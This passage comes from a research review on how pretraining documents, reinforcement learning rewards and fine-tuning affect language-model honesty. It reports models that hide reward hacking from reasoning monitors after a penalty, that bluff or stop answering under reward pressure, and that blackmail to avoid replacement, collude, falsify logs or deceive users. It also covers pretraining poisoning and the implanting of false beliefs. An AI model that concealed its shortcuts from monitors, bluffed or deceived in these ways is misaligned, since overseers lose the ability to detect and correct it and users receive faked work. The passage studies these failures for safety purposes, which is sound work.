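| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on both the documents and the conversations worked much better than training on either alone. When the conversations contained no written reasoning, models also trained on the documents did as well as models trained on 40 to 60 times as many conversations without them. When the conversations included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many if it had also been trained on the documents.

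That saving may be the main benefit. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B also reached a rate near zero without any documents, though Li and colleagues note that the test was by then too easy to show any remaining difference. For a developer with a large post-training budget, documents might make the same result cheaper without improving it.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about early training than its name suggests. Li and colleagues normally train a base model on the documents before it learns to be an assistant. For the email test, though, they started with models that had already been through post-training. One of them explained in their discussion with readers that they wanted to see whether the method could improve a finished model. The documents worked well there too, which suggests that what they explain may matter more than whether the model reads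 them before it becomes an assistant.

Li and colleagues then compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced harmful actions, as well as reasoning in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reasoning fell from 20 percent with the basic rules to 12 percent with the more detailed rules and 2 percent with the reasons.

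A rule against lying would be easy to reinterpret in this way. A model could treat a misleading but true statement as allowed, or a lie as acceptable because it helps the user. A spec that explained why people need to be able to trust what an assistant tells them might make such reinterpretations less likely. These results make that a reasonable guess, but the test measured leaks and threats to people, not false statements.

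### The trial on Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind tried a similar combination on Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model than the ones Tice and colleagues trained. A team there wrote a document listing the traits it wanted, and a larger Gemini model turned these into two kinds of training data. The first was forum threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini had the traits. The second was demonstrations, meaning conversations in which the assistant displayed the traits without mentioning them.

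The team used four tests that differed from the training data in various ways:

- Gemini plays a therapist, and another model plays a client who tries to get it to confirm a delusion.
- Gemini has to meet a performance target and could do so by breaking a rule.
- Gemini faces a conflict like the one in Li and colleagues' email test.
- Another model spends five turns trying to get Gemini to violate one of its traits, changing tactics as it goes.

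The therapist test comes closest to measuring honesty, because a model that knows a belief is delusional and confirms it anyway is lying to its client. The five-turn test can also show whether a model drops an opinion just because the user disagrees, which a single question can't.

Demonstrations improved the results on all four tests, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. Documents improved the results on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the demonstrations. This supports using both, but demonstrations look like the safer choice for a developer who can use only one.

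The team also asked its models open questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well the answers matched the trait list. Documents taught this knowledge much better than demonstrations did. However, the early models trained on documents could name the traits before they reliably displayed them in conversation. This is a particular problem for honesty, because a model that has read that Gemini never misleads people may tell users so before it is true. The model might even be sincere, having learned the claim as a fact about itself, but users would be trusting a false assurance.

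The final models' scores on general chat and coding were mostly unchanged, but the team spent many weeks on failed attempts, which often severely damaged the models' abilities. Such damage could also distort the safety tests, because a model that has lost the ability to use a tool may appear to be refusing to do something harmful, and may even give a false reason for not using it. The team thinks it helped to start from a pretrained model instead of a post-trained one, so that the documents did not overwrite what the model had learned about conversation.

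Many of the other problems came from patterns that looked harmless in any one example. When the team tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of unclear requests, it learned to ask all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". Many early documents described someone who criticized Gemini and then realized it had been right, and others read like corporate publicity. The team had a language model search the data for such patterns and rewrote its instructions to avoid them.

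The same thing could easily happen with honesty. If every document about an honest AI shows it admitting uncertainty, a model may learn to express doubt about things it knows, which would make it less honest. The best documents in the trial came from a fuller description of the traits that also explained when not to act on them and how to weigh them against each other. The team did not test these changes separately, so its advice is mostly informed guesswork.

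### Teaching honesty with invented evidence

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises an objection that would become more serious as models improve. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* presents it as speculation, in roughly these steps:

1. Language models write these documents, and nothing else in the corpus refers to the events in them. A capable model should be able to tell that someone made them up.
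2. A model may treat such text differently from real evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments with reliable and unreliable tags suggest that models can learn to do this.
3. Once a model understands what it is and how its developers trained it, it will have to make sense of the fact that they gave it a great deal of invented evidence about AI.
4. The corpus offers a story that fits. Parents raise their children on a false picture of the world, and the children discover the truth and rebel. A model that saw itself in those children might distrust its developers and deceive them.

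There is no direct evidence for the last step, and the post's author agreed in the discussion that the case for it is weak. The first step is harder to dismiss. A member of Li's team accepted that a capable enough model might eventually realize that some of its training documents were synthetic, and suggested making them more realistic and varied. That might delay the discovery, but it is an uncomfortable remedy for a developer trying to teach honesty, because it makes fabricated documents harder to recognize.

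Commenters on *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argued that a base model has no settled identity and so nothing to resent. By the time the model understands its situation, they said, the documents will already have given later training a good starting point. They added that the model will also have read synthetic text written for many other purposes, and may have no reason to single out the documents about AI. The author replied that documents that appear to describe the real world are different because they interfere with the model's beliefs about it.

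Another reply cites *Believe It or Not*, which found that the apparent source of a synthetic document made little difference to whether models believed it. If models don't discount doubtful sources now, the second step of the objection looks weak. But the paper's experiments used about 20 million tokens of documents, while Tice and colleagues' main models were trained on billions. *Believe It or Not* also found that implanted beliefs were fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge about the world, and a more knowledgeable model may detect more contradictions.

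The simplest response is for developers to label the documents as synthetic and explain to the model what they are for. Both the author and the critics support this, and one critic doubts that it would make the documents less effective. The experiments in which models continued to treat false claims as true despite explicit warnings suggest that this critic may be right, but they also suggest that a label would not stop a model from learning false details along with the intended lesson.

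Those details are a problem even if no model ever objects to them. One of Tice and colleagues' examples of good AI behavior is a news story with the dateline "San Francisco, July 2025". It reports on an experiment at an invented laboratory, where an AI chose to make its reasoning easier for people to follow. A model that believes the story has a false belief and may repeat it. Repeating it would be honest but not truthful by Evans and colleagues' definitions.

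The general message that AI assistants are honest is easier to defend. It may be untrue when the developer writes it, but it can become true of the model trained on it. A developer could also avoid most of the awkwardness by using obvious fiction, which isn't presented as fact. Fiction did badly in Tice and colleagues' comparison, but the stories also differed from the other documents in subject and in how much of their content was about AI. The more successful documents also included some science fiction and film summaries. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same scenarios work differently when presented as open fiction or as supposed news.

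The post's author would prefer training data that doesn't misrepresent the world at all, and gives the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude as an example. It sets out principles for Claude to follow and isn't meant to change what Claude believes about other things. Documents for model spec midtraining could be written the same way, since a developer can truthfully explain what it wants from a model and why. A commenter suggests upsampling real documents that would encourage a model to cooperate with people, but both the commenter and the post's author suspect that there aren't enough of them.

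## What post-training does to honesty

If post-training can make an ordinary base model reliably honest, a developer gains little by curating pretraining text for the same purpose. Recent experiments show that post-training can make models considerably more honest, but small mistakes in the rewards can also teach a model to bluff about things it knows.

### Rewarding good conduct directly

Demonstrations of good conduct improved results on all four tests in the Gemini 3 Flash trial. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tried reinforcement learning instead, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They had a language model write conversations that each tested one of 15 traits in one of 12 settings, such as health, law or engineering. The traits included truthfulness, openness about uncertainty, fairness and willingness to accept correction. Each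 conversation had its own grading criteria.

In one example, a user is writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. A good reply retracts the claim, doesn't invent another citation, and explains that the better evidence is for a different disease, ulcerative colitis.

These conversations made up 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning data. A baseline model used the same amount of computing power on ordinary data only. The researchers compared the two on 53 tests built independently of the training data. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of them, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty gains and three losses were statistically significant. The model improved on MASK and another test of deception, so some of the improvement was in honesty itself.

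The two models responded differently when a user asked for an encyclopedia paragraph about a hospital explosion. The user had only local videos and activists' statements, but wanted the paragraph to describe a confirmed airstrike and give details of the crater. The baseline model supplied the details, describing a circular crater several metres wide. The other model wrote that activists alleged an airstrike and that nobody had yet ruled out other causes.

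The reward seems to have mattered much more than the text. Seven of ten representative tests improved significantly when Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the traits, but none did when they kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. Pretraining has no such reward, so a developer couldn't get the same effect just by moving the conversations into pretraining.

The effects of training also carried over between subjects. A model trained to behave well only in conversations about health did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 tests about other things. For example, it avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the baseline. It also avoided deception in its written reasoning 66 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the baseline.

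Some of the improvement could come from refusing more often. The trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But on questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It may also have learned to recognize tests. On the 16 tests that used data from real users, it did better on 14, but by only 3.6 points on average, a smaller gain that is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

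Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested durability by telling both models to play a careless medical adviser and measuring the quality of their advice on five health and mental health tests. The baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Telling the models to play a careful adviser helped both about equally, so the trained model had not simply become harder to instruct.

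They then fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell on each test.

| Test | Loss, model before reinforcement learning | Loss, model trained on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

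The trained model still learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI did not reliably prevent this kind of spread, though the comparison isn't fair because the models and tests were different. The reduced spread also doesn't show that the traits were responsible. The baseline model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a lot of ordinary reinforcement learning might have made a model just as resistant.

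### Why guessing pays

Most post-training rewards are for getting something right, which can make a model less honest about what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who wants the highest mark on that exam should guess whenever they don't know the answer.

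Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. With one point per correct answer, it can expect 68 points if it guesses on the other 40 and 60 if it admits it doesn't know. A developer who trains the model on this score, or uses it to choose between versions, will end up with a model that guesses, even though about 32 of its answers are false.

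Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability q can then expect

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering. This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when q is greater than t. The table applies the rule to the same 100 questions. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but its formula gives 3.)

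| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if the model guesses | Score if it admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 36 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −28 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains invented claims. The researchers therefore doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to adopt explicit penalties for wrong answers.

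Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that reinforcement learning made a well-calibrated model less well calibrated. But they also cite evidence that post-training reduces other errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training may therefore make a model more truthful about well-known myths but overconfident about obscure facts.

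Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" on its AA-Omniscience test. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

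| Model | Effort setting | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 4% |

The rates don't show which stage of training caused the differences. Google may have rewarded abstention in post-training, or its models may differ because of their pretraining data. The measure also counts sincere mistakes as guesses, so a model with many false beliefs would get a high rate even if it never bluffed.

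### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The obvious remedy is to reward models for admitting ignorance. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models less willing to decline mathematics problems that have no answer. Adding such problems to the training data, and rewarding refusal only on those, made the models willing to decline again. But like the K2 Team's data, this teaches a model to recognize a kind of question, not the limits of its own knowledge.

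Penalties for wrong answers are more general but can make a model stop answering almost entirely. If a model is right with probability p and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, it does better by never answering once the penalty exceeds p/(1 − p). Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that answered about 70 percent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, which puts the limit at about 2.3. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, which corresponds to Kalai and colleagues' threshold of 90 percent, two runs ended with the model answering at most 3 percent of the problems.

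That model made almost no false claims about mathematics, but it claimed not to know how to solve problems it could mostly solve. This is as much a failure of honesty as bluffing, and tests that only count wrong answers would not detect it. Bottman and Oblomkov mention another study by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which models also stopped answering altogether under a harsh penalty but recovered under a milder one. A better-calibrated model could avoid the problem by answering only when it was confident enough, so the result may have more to do with small models than with penalties.

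### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

The mathematics experiment is one case of a general problem that Bottman and Oblomkov study, in which the trainer can check one kind of answer but not the other. Suppose a model has to classify code as correct or buggy. It can prove that code has a bug by giving an input on which the code fails, but no test can fully confirm that code is correct, because tests can only find bugs. A developer who rewards the answer "correct" on good code therefore also rewards it on any buggy code that passes the tests.

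The model receives a reward of b for answering "correct" and r for answering "buggy" with a working counterexample, which it finds with probability p. On a buggy program, it always receives b if it bluffs by answering "correct", and an average of pr if it makes an honest attempt. Bottman and Oblomkov used a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

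In a group of four honest attempts and four bluffs, with r = 1 and p = 0.7, the honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.7. If b is 0.5, the group average is 0.6, so the honest attempts are 0.1 above average and training reinforces them. If b is 0.8, the group average is 0.75 and training reinforces the bluffs. Honesty should therefore survive when pr is greater than b.

The researchers tested this prediction with two coding models, with the mathematics problems described above, and with logic puzzles in which a model says whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. For the puzzles, they deliberately paid for one of the two verdicts without requiring a proof. In every setting, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict on 20 percent of cases or fewer. This held without fitting any constants to the data, using only the value of p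 before reinforcement learning. (The coding runs at a ratio of 1.25 were still recovering when training stopped.)

Some runs slightly below 1 survived too, because the models got better at producing valid evidence as they trained. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a race between bluffs crowding out honest attempts and those attempts becoming more successful. To test this explanation, they ran a second version that rewarded the honest verdict at random, at the same average rate, whether or not the evidence was valid. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs with the real check survived and two ended between survival and collapse, while all nine with random rewards collapsed.

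The model's honesty can also fall for a while even when the ratio is high enough. "Correct" is the right answer for good programs, and early in training the model learns to give it more often there. It can't yet keep the two kinds of program fully apart, so it also starts to call more buggy programs correct. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest when

p × r/b > 1 + κ

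where κ is the strength of this pull from the good programs. (The p here is an average that gives more weight to programs on which the model still wavers.) The pull weakens once the model has settled its answers on good programs, and honesty then recovers.

On the logic puzzles, the dip was modest. In runs with ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99 percent to between 84 and 94 percent, then climbed back to at least 94 percent. On code, honesty fell nearly to zero at a ratio of 1.25. A developer who evaluated the model during that dip would conclude that the reward had failed. In the one run that trained only on buggy programs, there was no dip, but after 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy.

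Raising the reward for the honest verdict helps only up to a point, beyond which models start to judge correct programs faulty. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted a ceiling at a ratio of about 2.2 for the coding models. At a ratio of 2, the two models recognized correct programs about as often as before training (79 and 78 percent of the time). At a ratio of 3, they caught most of the bugs but recognized correct programs only 45 and 52 percent of the time. A reward for admitting faults might similarly teach an assistant to admit faults it doesn't have.

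One way to avoid the problem is to start with a generous reward for evidence and reduce it once the model has become good at producing evidence. On the harder logic puzzles, three runs that began this way stayed at least 67 percent honest at a final ratio of 0.92, calculated from the original model's success rate. Three runs trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent before ending no higher than 47 percent.

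A model that gives the wrong verdict may not be dishonest, since training could have changed what it takes to be true. Before reinforcement learning began, Bottman and Oblomkov therefore trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to tell true conclusions from false ones. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed on the easier puzzles. Given one true and one false conclusion, the probe still ranked them correctly 92 to 99 percent of the time.

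The models had evidently kept the distinction but stopped reporting it. However, the probe's original cutoff now classified 55 to 98 percent of the false conclusions as true, the same mistake the models were making in their answers. A sceptic could say that the models had partly come to believe their bluffs, and the probe alone can't settle that. A developer who used such a probe as a lie detector would have to recalibrate it after training, or it would miss most of the lies.

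The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, most settings had only one or two runs at each ratio, and nobody has shown that the threshold holds for open-ended conversation. The basic comparison seems likely to generalize, though. A grader often can't verify an assistant's report that "I checked, and it works," and rewarding confident reports reinforces this one whether or not the assistant checked.

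### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can sometimes see when a model cheats. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts less but did not take fewer of them.

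Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

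If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking in its reasoning about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause.

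Leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning isn't a lie by MASK's definition, because the model asserts nothing false. But the user may still receive a faked solution presented as real, and the developer has lost the easiest way to detect it. The result also fits Dearnaley's warning about raters, because the model's scores could have improved without the model becoming more honest. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

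### What survives under trained falsehoods

The losses described so far were accidents of reward design, but some developers deliberately train models to say false things. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies open models from Chinese companies, which often refuse questions or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models occasionally answer the same questions correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge.

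The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B, one of the models, answered least accurately. They used 10 to adjust their methods and 90 for testing. To grade the answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored OpenAI model and checked them with a Google model. For a question about how people in China commemorate the protests, the facts included candles and the image of the man who stood in front of the tanks.

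They then tried to get honest answers from Qwen3-32B and a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. None of the methods used material about the censored subjects.

| Method | What the experimenters did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text completion | Dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" replies | Many more true facts |
| Examples in the prompt | Put 16 truthful answers to TruthfulQA questions before the question | Large gains for both models |
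| Honesty fine-tuning | Trained the model on honest replies about unrelated subjects | Gains for both, and the best result for the smaller model |
| Starting the reply | Wrote the first words of the assistant's answer | More true facts, but also more falsehoods from the smaller model |
| Writing as the user | Had the model continue the user's side of the conversation | Worse than asking normally |

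Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model revealed 26 percent of the facts when the researchers asked normally and 73 percent after honesty fine-tuning. Plain text completion and examples in the prompt also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, which scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty without help. No method eliminated the false answers.

The methods taught the models nothing about these subjects, so the additional facts must have come from earlier training. This supports the view that post-training can determine what an assistant asserts without erasing the model's knowledge. Much of the censorship disappears in plain text completion, when the model continues a document in which a different AI speaks, which suggests that the censorship is tied to the assistant's role.

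Some methods that did not target honesty also helped, including putting unrelated chat in the prompt and fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and replies. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some methods work by interfering with the model's ability to hide things. If so, ordinary fine-tuning can weaken trained dishonesty, and there is no obvious reason why trained honesty would be more durable.

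The study also exposes a gap in MASK. These models give false answers even to neutral questions, so if a model repeated the official line every time, MASK would record it as a sincere belief, not a lie. A developer could hide this kind of dishonesty from the benchmark just by training the model to give the false answer consistently.

The models could still recognize their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models judged nearly as well as the uncensored one. Asking the models directly to confess was less reliable. Qwen3-32B admitted most of its falsehoods but also confessed after some accurate answers, and the smaller model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones.

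Some of the honesty fine-tuning trained the models to confess to deception in an earlier reply. This didn't make Qwen3-32B better at identifying its false answers, and it helped the smaller model only slightly. Casademunt and colleagues think such training may make a model confess more often whether or not it has lied. They suggest training models to be well calibrated about their own falsehoods instead, but they have not tried this.

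Casademunt and colleagues left one model out of their study because it lied too rarely. DeepSeek had made it by training Llama, an American model without this censorship, to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They think the model may have lied less because it was built on Llama. If so, what a model learned before post-training can limit how much dishonesty it later picks up. But the imitation training may instead have contained little about the censored subjects.

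## Whether the effects of pretraining data survive later training

DeepSeek's Llama-based model may have lied less because of what Llama learned before DeepSeek trained it. But this is only one model, and nobody varied its pretraining data to test this explanation. Other researchers have varied the pretraining data and then trained the models further. The effect of the data lasted in some experiments and faded or reversed in others.

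### The argument that models spring back

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to undo what a model learned in fine-tuning and return it to what it learned in pretraining. Supporters of early training often cite this result.

The theory treats a model as a program for compressing text. The better a model predicts a dataset, the fewer bits it needs to store it, so compression shows how well the model fits the data. The theory involves three datasets:

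- D₁ is the pretraining text.
- D₂ is the alignment data, which is much smaller.
- D₃ is the data for some later fine-tuning, which is smaller still.

Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. Let k = |D₁| ÷ |D₂| and l = |D₃| ÷ |D₂|, where the bars mean the size of a dataset. If k is much larger than 1 and l is much smaller than 1, the theorem says that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), with both derivatives above zero.

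This means that adding more of the later data makes the model fit both earlier datasets worse, but its fit to the alignment data worsens roughly k times as fast. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The printed formula for γ would make higher values better, but the paper's text treats them as worse, and the theorem makes sense only that way. If all of Olmo 3's post-training counts as alignment data, k is about 130.

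Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. A larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same pull.

The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets combined, so pretraining data has an advantage because of its size, not because it comes first. Adding honest documents to a corpus may therefore give them little protection. Tice and colleagues' set of good examples was not much larger than their fine-tuning data, so if it counts as a separate dataset, the theorem implies that it would resist change little more than the fine-tuning data would. The theorem also relies on an idealized compression scheme and on an assumption that a few patterns in each dataset are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name that assumption as the main weakness of the theory.

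They tested two consequences. The first, resistance, is that pushing a model back towards its base state should be easier than pushing it further away. They fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on a dataset split into three equal parts, saving a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies on replies from later ones (forwards) and later copies on replies from earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. In the nine that used TruthfulQA, the losses were around 0.2 and the gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.060. Loss also depends on how predictable the replies are, so training backwards may have given a lower loss only because the earlier copies wrote more predictable replies.

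The second consequence, rebound, is that a model should revert faster the further fine-tuning has moved it. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples (positive film reviews in one task, safe replies in the other), then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster, then levelled off. The first drop was steeper in larger models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

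These experiments are fairly good evidence that fine-tuning is fragile, which is a problem for honesty instilled that way. They provide much less evidence about honesty instilled during pretraining. The bad examples trained the models directly to give bad replies, so it is hard to tell whether the models were returning to their base behavior or just learning the new data. The researchers also varied the amount of pretraining text but not its content. They suggest that cleaning the pretraining data could help, but don't consider it cost-effective.

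Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite the paper as showing that behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust than fine-tuned behaviour, but that claim goes beyond what the paper tested. The advantage from their own documents did not survive unrelated instruction-tuning.

### False claims that outlast post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, varied the content of the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They corrupted 0.1 percent of the data to achieve one of four aims, then put the models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

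Attempts to make a model produce gibberish, reveal private instructions, or favour particular products or false claims all left measurable effects after post-training. The fourth aim, getting a model to comply with harmful requests, failed, but this can't be attributed to post-training because the models had never learned to comply coherently.

The result on false claims bears most directly on this question. After post-training, models with a tiny share of false claims in their pretraining data still leaned towards the wrong answer to simple factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller. They also did this when the questions had new wording, and any user could have encountered the errors.

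That is a loss of truthfulness by the definitions used here, but the models may still have been sincere. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers and did not test whether the models had learned the correct one. The post-training also aimed at general helpfulness and safety, so it did little to correct these particular claims. An uncorrected error can evidently survive post-training, but a habit of honesty might not survive training that rewards guessing.

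Two other studies also suggest that the effects of pretraining data survive later training. After identical post-training, Tice and colleagues' model whose pretraining data included good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. In Sam and colleagues' study, the models that stayed safest after fine-tuning on mathematics were those whose safety material was introduced in the first fifth of pretraining. But neither Tice and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of training leading models.

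### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

In March 2026, a team at OpenAI led by Tomek Korbak, who had also led the 2023 study of tagging, ran a test with reinforcement learning. They made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AI systems behaving well (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly. The third version did not get this additional training.

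All three versions then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training, which could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The three versions did about equally well on tests of science and programming.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Two-option questions on which the documents were based | Good documents best, bad documents worst |
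| Two-option questions from a textbook | Same order, smaller gaps |
| Deception in production-like chats | Good and bad documents about equal |
| Chance to blackmail someone to avoid replacement | Good documents best |
| Difficult choices affecting people's well-being | Bad documents best |
| Agentic tests, averaged | No significant difference |

Of the experiment's tests, the deception test comes closest to measuring honesty. OpenAI built it from real ChatGPT conversations that had reliably led a model to deceive the user. Each version of the model wrote the next reply, and a separate model checked that version's written reasoning for deception. Versions trained on millions of tokens about trustworthy AI did not clearly do better than those trained on millions of tokens about untrustworthy AI. The test would miss a version that deceived users without mentioning it in its reasoning, but there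 is no obvious reason why that would favour either set of documents.

In the agentic tests, the models could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems. The version trained on good documents did best on tests for colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on a test that involved checking a long document.

More reinforcement learning generally had a larger effect than the documents. Scores improved on every chat test except the blackmail one as this training continued, even though it included no safety training. With either kind of document, the model behaved at least as well on the chat tests as it did with none. The researchers suggest that training on any documents about AI misconduct may make the issue more salient to a model and so help it learn good conduct later. They don't have a good explanation for why bad documents sometimes worked better.

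The test has clear limits. It used a single dataset of invented scenarios, and its 340 million tokens were about a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues' main model read. The documents were added only in midtraining, and OpenAI acknowledges that the effects of text added earlier might last longer. All three versions also scored much higher on the two-option questions than Tice and colleagues' models had, so the documents had less room to raise the scores.

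Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got a more encouraging result when they trained Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that follow it. The rate of blackmail in a test like OpenAI's fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In their experiments, gains from documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged.

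### Defending a belief and learning from it

Documents can certainly change what a model says it believes. Slocum and colleagues, in *Believe It or Not*, ran some of the most thorough tests of how deep such beliefs go. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents about one false fact at a time, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then looked for three signs of real belief:

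- **Generality:** the model uses the claim in related work, for example when it writes code for an oven or estimates a bakery's maintenance costs.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps to the claim when told that its training included something false, or when another model argues against it for four turns.
- **Internal representation:** a classifier that separates true from false statements by the model's internal state counts the claim as true.

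The models passed most of these tests unless the claim was absurd. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. A stricter classifier could still distinguish most of the false claims from real knowledge, though it missed the most plausible ones.

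Stating the false fact in a prompt worked much less well, because the model abandoned it under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by training models to accept facts listed in their prompts. The trained models held the beliefs more firmly than a model given the same prompt without this training, but they were still more likely to abandon them in longer arguments than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

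Slocum and colleagues tested whether beliefs survive argument, but not whether they survive further training. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested that in *Shallow Beliefs*. Learning to hack rewards can cause emergent misalignment, and telling the model in its training prompts that hacking is acceptable can prevent that misalignment. Jose and Stastny tried to give a model the same message beforehand, through documents.

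1. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) explaining that reward hacking helps developers find flaws and is compatible with good conduct.
2. They checked whether it believed this, using many of Slocum and colleagues' tests.
3. They gave it reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating.
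4. They measured misalignment in general, including blackmail, framing a colleague and deceiving users without being asked to.

The documents seemed to work at step 2. The model expressed far more approval of reward hacking than before, argued for that view in debate, and rated its own hacks more leniently. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. It did worse on all ten parts of the scale, including the one for deceiving users. Putting the message in the training prompt kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to hack.

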